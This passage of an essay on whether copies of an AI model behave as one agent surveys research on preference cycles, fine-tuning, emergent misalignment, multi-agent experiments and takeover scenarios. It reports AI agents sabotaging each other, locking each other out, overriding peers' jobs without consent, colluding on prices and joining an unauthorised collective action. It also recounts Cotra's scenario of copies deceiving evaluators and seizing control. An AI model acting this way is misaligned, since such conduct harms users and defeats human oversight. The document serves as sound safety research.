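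The two studies are compatible, since a mixture can predict answers better than a single ranking without reproducing them exactly. Both sets of researchers asked about each pair separately, so neither study shows whether a copy that compares several pairs in one conversation would stay with one ranking. In the mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted, the model draws a ranking separately for each question. If Condorcet's three rankings were equally likely, a copy that did this would give circular answers one time in three, while a copy that kept its first ranking never would. A very large population would have the same majority preferences either way, but in a team of three or five copies the difference could matter a good deal.

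### Language models as judges

Developers often have one language model judge the answers of others, and these judgments can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgments in all four scenarios it tested. They generally became more common as the compared models came closer in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less transitive throughout. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise found that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B was less transitive than GPT-4o.

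Both results are consistent with the drop in cycles that Mazeika and colleagues saw in more capable models. They also suggest that the remaining cycles mostly involve options of nearly equal value, where a wrong choice makes little difference. But agents that search for plans may well produce many plans that are almost equally good, and they could use time and computing power switching between them.

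According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier researchers tried six prompt templates and achieved only limited improvement in consistency. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* found that judges became more accurate but less transitive when they reasoned step by step before comparing two answers. This is a reason to doubt that reasoning alone would remove the cycles that Wasson and colleagues found. Having the judge score each answer separately left hardly any intransitivity. Scores put all the answers on one scale, so they cannot form a cycle. A developer who wanted consistent choices from a group of copies would probably do better to collect scores than votes on pairs.

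### How alike the answers of different runs and models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much language models repeat themselves and one another. They selected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as one for a social media page motto, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. The study covers more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. To compare two responses, they converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the similarity of the lists, where 1 is the maximum.

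When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word.

These figures need a standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired responses, between 0.1 and 0.2, but describe it only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer standard in the responses of 43 of the original models. They chose pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief.

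| Pairs of responses | Similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | about 0.11 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 (median) | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 (average) | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, same model | above 0.8 (average) in 79% of cases | Jiang and colleagues |

Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded a similarity of 0.8, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Some convergence remains, since responses to the same request in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Neither study has a human comparison, so it is unknown whether 50 people would have given less similar responses.

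Text similarity is also an unreliable measure of whether copies rank options alike. Two copies could write reports on plans A and B that differ only in the last line, where one recommends A and the other B. The similarity score would be high, but their votes would cancel out. Two copies could also recommend the same plan for the same reasons in very different words.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Suppose each of these responses came from a copy that ranks the river first. The river would then beat every other metaphor by a large majority, so no cycle could include it. But majority preferences might still form a cycle among less popular metaphors, such as a weaver, a sculptor and a pickpocket, because a copy's first choice doesn't show how it ranks the rest. If the river were ruled out, the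 group could be left with that cycle.

Mazeika and colleagues compared models' utilities rather than their text, and found that the more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities, even if they came from different developers. They suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, copies of one model should be at least as similar, because they share all of their original training. Models in the same family don't always have similar preferences, though. Chawla and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the preferences of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B about the runaway car.

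Models also share mistakes. Gradient Institute's explainer *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If wrong answers were random, two models that both missed a question with four possible answers would agree only a third of the time. The study measured errors, not preferences, but it gives another reason to doubt that copies depart from a common ranking independently.

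### How far fine-tuning moves preferences

A modest amount of further training can change many of a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly simulated with a larger model. They went through 10,196 training questions twice and tested the model on 2,550 others. Its choices matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards.

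These figures imply that the original model and its fine-tuned copy disagreed on between 17.4% and 36.2% of the questions. When a question has two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one of them matches the assembly and the other does not. A developer could use the same method to make a varied population of copies more alike, by training them all towards one target, or to divide it, by training copies towards different targets.

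Splitting a population of copies between two versions of a model would not normally produce cycles, because the more common version would hold a majority. A cycle needs at least three versions, each with less than half the copies, whose rankings conflict in the way Condorcet described. A firm that fine-tuned one model separately for its sales, legal and engineering departments could unintentionally create three versions of that size, but whether their rankings conflicted in this way would depend on what the versions learned.

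In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. A developer who fine-tunes one copy of a model for a narrow task therefore cannot assume that its unrelated preferences still match those of the other copies.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but varying from one question to another. They found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the original model partly determines on which questions a fine-tuned copy will change. Copies with similar narrow training might then shift on the same questions and form a bloc with its own shared ranking,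 instead of scattering at random. This is an inference from scores for single answers, as Zhang and colleagues did not have the models rank options.

A shared base model may also help preferences spread. In experiments on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a "teacher" model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes picked up the trait and named the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but generally not when their base models differed.

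*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports in its summary that Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers have since shown it with Gemma-3-4B-it. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its own models for customers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the effect in those models.

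If copies learn from one another's output, subliminal learning could make their preferences more alike without anyone noticing. It could also spread a new preference to only some copies. A developer who trained half of a population on one teacher's text and half on another's might create two blocs, even though the training data looked harmless. In both cases, a shared base makes preferences easier to pass on but does not determine what they are.

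### A direct count of majority cycles

A brief search in October 2026 found no study that elicits rankings of three or more options from fine-tuned copies of one model and counts the majority cycles. The nearest result was theoretical. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about random preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. The argument divides the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has at least some fixed chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none does shrinks exponentially as groups are added. Copies of one model are unlikely to meet the assumption of random preferences, so the cycles among them still need to be counted.

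Such a count would not be expensive. A researcher could fine-tune one open-weight model in 31 ways, varying the data for some versions and only the random order of the data for others, and have each version compare ten plans for the same task. Ten plans make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Asking about every pair in both orders and four wordings takes 360 short answers per version, or 11,160 for all 31. Each version should count as one voter, because running the same version a thousand times would measure its preferences more precisely but would not show how other versions vote.

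The researcher would need comparison groups of the same size: exact copies with identical instructions, exact copies with different instructions, and unrelated models. If unrelated models cycled no more often than the fine-tuned copies, the shared base would not explain the lack of cycles. If 31 voters ranked the plans at random, their majority votes would cycle on about 8.5% of sets of three plans. Some of the plans should also refer to the copy itself, for example by giving more computing power to "your task", since even exact copies can cycle over how to divide something.

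The study should separate cycles in a single copy's choices from cycles in the majority vote across copies. Each copy should therefore compare all the pairs again in a single conversation, which would show whether it keeps to one ranking. The researcher could then remove the copies whose choices form cycles and count the majority cycles again. Any that remained would come from disagreement among consistent copies, as in Condorcet's example. Because near ties can produce cycles by chance, a cycle should count only if it appears separately in both halves of the answers.

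If every copy has a ranking, even a simple agreement rate would be useful, because a very high rate limits how often the group can cycle. Each majority in a cycle must be at least 50%, and the three can total at most 200%. Disagreement within a cycle is therefore lowest when one vote is unanimous and the other two are evenly split. Two copies picked at random would then disagree, on average, on about a third of the three pairs, so the share of sets of three that cycle can be at most about three times the overall rate of disagreement. If two copies typically disagreed on 2% of pairs, no more than about 6% of the sets could cycle. The 17% to 36% disagreement between Llama and its fine-tuned copy is far too high for this limit to help much.

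The same answers would test the conjecture that copies with different instructions still order the options along a common line. All of this should happen before the copies have any contact with each other.

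## Experiments and incidents with interacting copies

In experiments where copies of a model can react to one another's choices, copies in the same situation tend to make the same choice, while copies with conflicting assignments work against each other despite having the same weights. Most of these experiments offer only two options or never ask for a ranking, so they show how much copies agree but not whether their majority preferences cycle.

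### Agreeing on a word

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had language models play a "naming game". In each encounter, two agents picked at random from a population choose one of two words at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees its partner's choice and remembers its last five encounters. Each agent is told to maximise its own points, with no mention of the population's size or any need for everyone to agree.

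All agents in a population ran on the same model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 or Qwen's QwQ-32B. The 11 word pairs included "her"/"his" and "short"/"tall". Flint and colleagues chose pairs that earlier research had linked to social bias so they could compare one agent's bias with a group's.

Calling a language model for every choice in a population of thousands would be very expensive. But an encounter has four possible results, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can be in only 1,365 states. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in each state, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of any size. The simulations closely matched runs that called the models directly.

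They compared each model's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the results of 1,000 games among 24 agents. Interaction had three different effects:

- It could amplify a preference. Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" from the start, and their groups settled on it more often than the initial leaning would suggest.
- It could create a preference. GPT-4o agents had no initial leaning between "White" and "African", but their groups usually settled on "African".
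- It could reverse a preference. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The direction also varied between models. When the words were "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings.

Larger populations were more predictable. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the chance that a group which agreed would agree on "African" rose with its size:

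| Agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | about 100% |

Above a certain population size, every simulated population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

A few populations never agreed. Large Llama populations often failed to agree on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more", and small Qwen populations failed to agree on "husband" or "wife" in a small share of games. For "less" and "more", Flint and colleagues calculate that unanimity on either word is unstable in a large Llama population, so even a group that began almost unanimous would drift back to a mixture of the two.

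#### How a group can reverse its members' preference

Copies of one model can settle on the word that each of them initially likes less, because only an agent's first choice depends on its initial leaning alone. Later choices also depend on what it remembers, and a model may favour a different word after a disagreement.

Suppose that agents choose word X 60% of the time in the first round and remember only their last encounter. After a match they repeat the word, and after a mismatch they choose Y 80% of the time. In the first round, 36% of encounters match on X, 16% match on Y and 48% are mismatches. In a large population, the share choosing X in the second round is therefore 36% plus a fifth of 48%, or about 46%. It falls to 31% in the third round and eventually to zero. Two agents who play only each other would still settle on X 39% of the time, mostly because they have a 36% chance of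 matching on X in the first round and never changing. The same rule can therefore produce both the reversal and the effect of group size.

The models' actual behaviour is more complicated, but Flint and colleagues use a similar calculation for very large populations. For most combinations of model and word pair, unanimity is stable either only on the word that usually wins, or on both words, with the typical starting mix leading to the usual winner. In the second case, a population that began with nearly everyone using the other word would keep using it.

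An analyst who asked a thousand separate Llama copies to choose between "straight" and "gay" would get a clear majority for "straight" and make the wrong prediction about a group. Questioning one copy at a time can still provide the information needed for a correct prediction, since all 1,365 probabilities come from this method. But the analyst would have to ask how a copy responds to each possible history, not just what it prefers at the outset.

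#### What two words cannot test

The naming game with only two options tests agreement but not transitivity. Researchers could test transitivity by running a separate population on each pair of three words, A, B and C. Each population might settle firmly on one word, yet the three results could still form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. The researchers would need to record only 4,095 probabilities for each model. A game with all three words at once would show only the population's first choice.

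The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The game is also very simple, though Flint and colleagues tried a version in which agents exchange short justifications for their choices. Groups still developed preferences that single agents lacked, and these were still stronger in larger populations, but the test was too limited to show whether reversals also persist.

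### Agents who can see the whole group

In the naming game, an agent learns about the population only through its own partners. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, let each agent see everyone's choice. They gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random, then picked one agent at a time, showed it all the others' current choices and asked it to choose again. A run ended when the agents had chosen about ten times each on average. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, as Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

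With 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference by a single number, β, which they call the majority force. If m is the share of agents who support the first option minus the share who support the second, an agent chooses the first option with probability

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

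When β is 0, the agent ignores the others and chooses at random. If the group is split 60–40, m is 0.2, and an agent with a β of 1 chooses the more popular option 59.9% of the time, which is not quite enough to maintain the lead. An agent with a β of 3 chooses it 77% of the time, so the lead grows. The critical value is therefore 1, the same as Raffaelli and Marsili's value for conforming voters with two options. The formula fitted nine of the ten models well. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which went somewhat against the majority when the split was close.

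A β above 1 gives the group a lasting majority but not necessarily complete agreement. Even when everyone else has the same opinion, an agent with a β of 2 chooses the other option about 1.8% of the time. A group of 50 therefore averages about one dissenter and is often unanimous, while a group of 1,000 averages about 18 and is almost never unanimous. The expected number of dissenters in a group of N falls to about one when β reaches half the natural logarithm of N. De Marzo and colleagues use this threshold, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

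Larger groups also tend to have a weaker majority force, which makes unanimity harder still. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups stop reaching unanimity at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents failed to agree, so the program split them by opinion and started again with each group. It repeated this until the groups were small enough to agree.

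Majority voting does not require unanimity. In a group of 1,000 with 18 dissenters, the majority preference is still quite clear. Groups with β below 1 are harder to predict because they have no lasting majority.

Group size appears to have opposite effects in the two studies, since larger groups became more certain of their choice in the naming game but found it harder to agree in De Marzo's study. Flint and colleagues attribute this to their own agents learning from individual partners, while De Marzo's see the state of the whole population. The outcome is also more predictable in the naming game, where a large GPT-4o population agrees on the same word every time. In De Marzo's formula neither option has an advantage, so two groups of the same model could each agree completely and still choose opposite options.

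Agents have also acted together outside such simple games. In July 2026, over 90% of 533 OpenAI agents already in contact with one another joined an unauthorised collective action, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Because the agents came from two models and influenced one another, the figure cannot show how many copies of one model would have made the same choice independently.

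### The same choice in the same situation

Copies can also make the same choice without any contact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time and had to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents wrote short fiction with no guidance about its subject, and several, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a swarm had to make "something impressive", over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

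Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and model. When all three are the same or similar, agents are likely to act alike, even with a huge number of actions to choose from. This supports the first step of the argument for treating copies as one agent, but only for first choices.

Agents that made the same choice did not necessarily work together. Those that chose similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another. In a further experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single agent managing all the queues would have had no reason to compete with itself for a place.

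Anthropic saw something similar in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents could talk to one another, yet they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. An analyst who treated them as one agent trying to earn as much as possible would have expected them to cooperate. But each agent's goal concerned its own reward, so identical reasoning led them all to a result that none wanted.

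Similar agents did cooperate in a pricing game, where three to eight sellers with the same costs each tried to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. The sellers' goals were as self-referring as those of the players who defected, so knowing that copies will behave alike is not enough to predict whether they will cooperate.

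Copies that start out identical may also become less alike as they work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a forum, and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Agents can specialise and still share a goal, and specialising often helps a team, but it means that copies soon have different information, even if they began with the same context.

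Differences in information alone can make a group of copies choose differently from a single copy. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to pick one of two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%.

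The agents in each group had the same weights and the same aim, but most groups preferred an option that any member would have rejected if it had known everything the group knew. An analyst who predicted a group's vote by asking what one copy would do with all the facts would usually have been wrong. Predicting the vote requires knowing which facts come up in discussion and how much importance the agents give them.

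### Copies with conflicting assignments

Anthropic also gave copies assignments that they could not all complete. Three instances of the same model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

All the models tested quickly assumed that the other instances were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. Some runs ended when one instance took away the others' access, or when all but one gave up. In others, the instances worked out that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, agreed on a truce and in some cases asked for a human to decide.

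The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or did not end at all. Runs that ended in a truce were not always peaceful, since instances of Mythos 5 and of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, sometimes locked the others out before negotiating. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may take forceful action sooner.

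Shared weights did not prevent the conflict, but they may have affected how it ended. Three instances of Mythos 5 are likely to find the same kind of compromise acceptable, and three instances of Opus 4.6 are likely to keep escalating in the same way. The copies pursued their goals in similar ways but disagreed completely about the result. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for instances of their own model family than for other models. This does not establish whether such consideration is strong enough to outweigh an assigned goal.

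#### Conflict without a cycle

Anthropic did not ask the instances to rank the three languages, but it is possible to work out what a vote would have shown under different assumptions. In some runs the languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript. Each instance presumably put its own language first, and everything then depends on the second choices:

| Instance | Second choices that produce a cycle | Second choices from a shared order |
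|---|---|---|
| Rust | Rust, Go, TypeScript | Rust, Go, TypeScript |
| Go | Go, TypeScript, Rust | Go, Rust, TypeScript |
| TypeScript | TypeScript, Rust, Go | TypeScript, Rust, Go |

The first set of rankings is Condorcet's example again. In the second set, the instances agree that Rust is best, followed by Go and then TypeScript, but each moves its own language to the top. Rust then beats Go and TypeScript, and Go beats TypeScript, each by two votes to one, so there is no cycle.

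The majority follows the shared order whenever there are at least three copies and each has a different option to defend. In a vote between two options, only the copy defending the lower-ranked one votes against that order. With ten copies, every vote would be nine to one. Shared training could easily produce such an order, because copies of one model probably have much the same opinion of Rust, Go and TypeScript.

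Copies that are sabotaging one another's work could still have a transitive majority preference. A researcher who collected their rankings would then find no cycles, but would learn very little about how the copies would behave. The majority preference would matter only if the copies agreed to vote and to accept the result.

Some instances of Mythos 5 did agree to hold a tournament to see which language performed best, and the instances working on Go and TypeScript accepted defeat and abandoned their original instructions. But in one run, the Rust instance's reasoning shows that it looked for criteria that would seem neutral and still favour Rust. Choosing the criteria gave it much the same power as a chairman who sets the order of votes.

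### One agent for each user

Open sabotage may be less common than ordinary competition, in which agents serve different people who all need the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. It tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios. The team and the coordinator ran on the same model, so the comparison comes close to a direct test of unified-agent reasoning. It shows how closely a group of copies matches the results that one copy would get if it were in charge of the whole task.

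The scenarios came from four settings. Researchers shared a budget for computing, programmers shared a limited number of chances to merge their code before a deadline, patients competed for appointments at a full clinic, and groups of friends or travellers placed a joint order or booking. In the first three settings, Paliskara and colleagues scored the outcome for the group. These are the results for the two Claude models when the team's agents could communicate:

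| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent cases handled successfully) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as to order only a side dish. The coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

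When the teams shared a computing budget, many agents never acted, and this failure became more common as teams grew. The share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also interfered with each other's work. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled down other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent that overrode its peers may sometimes have done a coordinator's job.

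Missing information explains only part of the gap. In the clinic, the facts that made a case urgent sometimes arrived over several calls, which might reach different agents. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run, but the patient still had no appointment. More communication did not reliably help. Opus 5 teams handled 81% of cases successfully when agents had no direct channel and 69.5% when they could send messages. Agents could read shared patient notes in both setups.

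Better instructions closed the gap between teams and their coordinator in some settings. When Paliskara and colleagues told clinic agents not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call, Opus 5 teams reached 95% and overtook their coordinator. With a shared computing budget, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but not teams of 16. Making agents read their messages before they committed to anything rescued more failed joint orders than rerunning the scenario did.

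Code merging offers the clearest evidence about rankings. Each agent knew what its own user wanted, but the team had no common order of priority. For any two pieces of code that a team merged, it merged the more valuable one first only 19% to 49% of the time, no better than a random order would have done. The coordinator got the order right at least 97% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent, whose first message dropped the last item on the list. With these changes, teams of either Claude model achieved 97% of the best possible value, more than the coordinator had. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the list alone, while Sonnet 5 teams without a lead also needed an instruction to drop the last item.

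These results with the list come from only five runs of each of three scenarios, but they suggest that the teams could act on a shared ranking but had lacked one, even though the agents had the same weights. The agents could have worked out a rough order by comparing their users' needs, as the coordinator did, but each had started with a request from one user and mostly acted on that.

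## Whether a group without cycles can be treated as one agent

Teams of agents acted almost like a single coordinator once every member had the same list of priorities. Some writers on catastrophic risk expect copies of an advanced model to share priorities that closely without being given a list.

### The case for expecting copies to act as one

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that the leading AI systems of any one period will probably all be aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intended, or all be misaligned. His reasons are mostly economic. Whoever builds the first advanced system can afford to run many copies, and fine-tuning one for a new job is cheaper than training another from scratch. Most other organisations would buy or license that system. Those that wanted their own would copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training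 run is expensive. Developers would then use the first system to help build the next, and its alignment or misalignment would carry over. Less careful organisations might eventually train something comparable, but by then the leading systems would be far more advanced.

If Hubinger is right, people facing misaligned AIs could not count on help from aligned AIs of similar power. He also expected such similar systems to coordinate very easily. Deceptive copies could all behave well until the best moment and then act together, so people might never get a warning from a failed attempt.

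Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes a scenario of this kind. An imaginary company, Magma, trains a model named Alex on many sorts of tasks, largely with human feedback, and then sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on scientific and technical research. The copies design better chips, earn money for more hardware and improve their own software, so they soon become more numerous and more capable. Humans still give instructions and rewards, but they can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising. Cotra calls the copies in the data centre the "Alex civilization". During training, Alex learned to appear safe while misleading its evaluators whenever that earned more reward. Once the copies are powerful enough, they can expect more reward from seizing control of their rewards than from continuing to obey.

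Cotra's argument doesn't depend on the copies wanting reward. If they want something else, she argues, human control would probably still prevent them from getting it. This makes her argument less exposed to Condorcet's problem than it first looks. Copies with quite different goals could still agree to take control rather than leave humans in charge, and a choice between two options cannot produce a cycle. They would disagree later, over how to take control and what to do with it.

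She describes the scenario as heavily simplified, and she expects slower progress with more division of labour between different models. Even in the scenario, the copies specialise through further training, and Magma keeps training Alex on the results of their work. She also mentions a family of safety methods that reward copies of Alex for exposing one another's lies. These methods would deliberately give the copies conflicting goals, each referring to the copy that holds it, although she thinks the methods would need great care to work.

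#### Replies about fine-tuning

Several people who replied to Hubinger asked what exactly would be homogeneous. One critic accepted that future systems would use similar algorithms, but expected developers to fine-tune them on very different data and thought alignment would depend heavily on that fine-tuning. Another reply suggested that fine-tuning can produce "more-or-less a different model". Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mainly points it towards a task and leaves its underlying goals mostly unchanged.

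The experiments with insecure code are evidence against Hubinger's view here, because narrow training changed the models' answers to unrelated questions. But copies with similar fine-tuning might still change in the same way.

The same critic thought the argument for easy coordination would also apply to humans, who are structurally very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate. The critic added that even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. Hubinger agreed that AIs serving different users would have such goals, but expected copies to cooperate over them fairly well. The later experiments only partly support this expectation. Three instances of Mythos 5 with conflicting tasks nearly always reached a truce, but instances of some older models seldom did.

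The critic listed several ways people might be warned of the danger in time. For example, an incompetent AI might get caught, or one about to be replaced might try a plan it knew would probably fail. Similarity between AIs would make only one of these warnings less likely, the one in which one AI exposes another. Another participant sided with Hubinger and compared deceptive AIs to a crew planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised collective action that investigators could study afterwards, so agents that act together don't always wait until nobody can stop them. But Hubinger's claim was about AIs that deceive deliberately and plan far ahead, and the incident does not settle what those AIs would do.

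A later comment on Cotra's scenario raised a more basic doubt about treating a model's copies as one agent, because some might scheme while others do not. If a few copies tried to take over while many equally powerful copies helped people, the outlook would be very different from one in which "Alex" as a whole had turned against Magma. An analyst who treats the model as one agent from the start will miss this case.

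### Back to the single model

If all the copies hold the same ranking, which is the most similarity defenders of unified-agent reasoning could ask for, the majority preference is that ranking. The group is then exactly as consistent and as goal-directed as one copy. A model might rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire but do little to bring about the ones it ranks highest. A million copies of it voting together would produce the same ranking and might also do little to bring those outcomes about. Identical rankings therefore remove the problem of combining preferences, but they leave open whether a single capable model has consistent goals.

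Many writers on AI safety have thought that mathematics answers this. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses between gambles as if it were maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: this has to hold for indifference as well as for strict preference.
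- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another mixture is worse.

A coherence argument adds the premises that an agent who violates these conditions will sometimes throw away things it values, and that sufficiently advanced AIs will not do that. The conclusion is that such AIs will maximise expected utility. Johan Gustafsson argues carefully for the first premise in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In each of his arguments, an agent that violates a condition ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

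#### Thornley's objection

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines the theorems usually cited for the argument and finds that none supports it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than some alternative, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

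Thornley thinks completeness is the weakest condition. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. The gap seems to leave the agent open to exploitation, since it might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley argues that an agent with transitive strict preferences that knows what trades are coming and can plan ahead never has to act against its preferences to follow this rule. Avoiding losses therefore doesn't require completeness, which Gustafsson assumes when arguing for the other three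 conditions.

One commenter answered with a short proof that an agent's strict preferences contain no cycle if it puts a price on every possible switch between states of the world and nobody can profit by leading it through a series of switches back to where it started. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles falls well short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Another comment on *There are no coherence theorems* compared its title to declaring that "there are no voting impossibility theorems" because Arrow's assumptions might not hold. Thornley replied that he had taken his definition of a coherence theorem from earlier writers. The comparison is fair and applies to both sides, because the coherence theorems, like Arrow's theorem, matter only where their assumptions hold.

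#### Groups that complete their preferences by contract

*Why Not Subagents?* contains a different reply that applies directly to groups. John and David share a pizza and are sometimes offered a swap, which either can veto. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they have preferential gaps.

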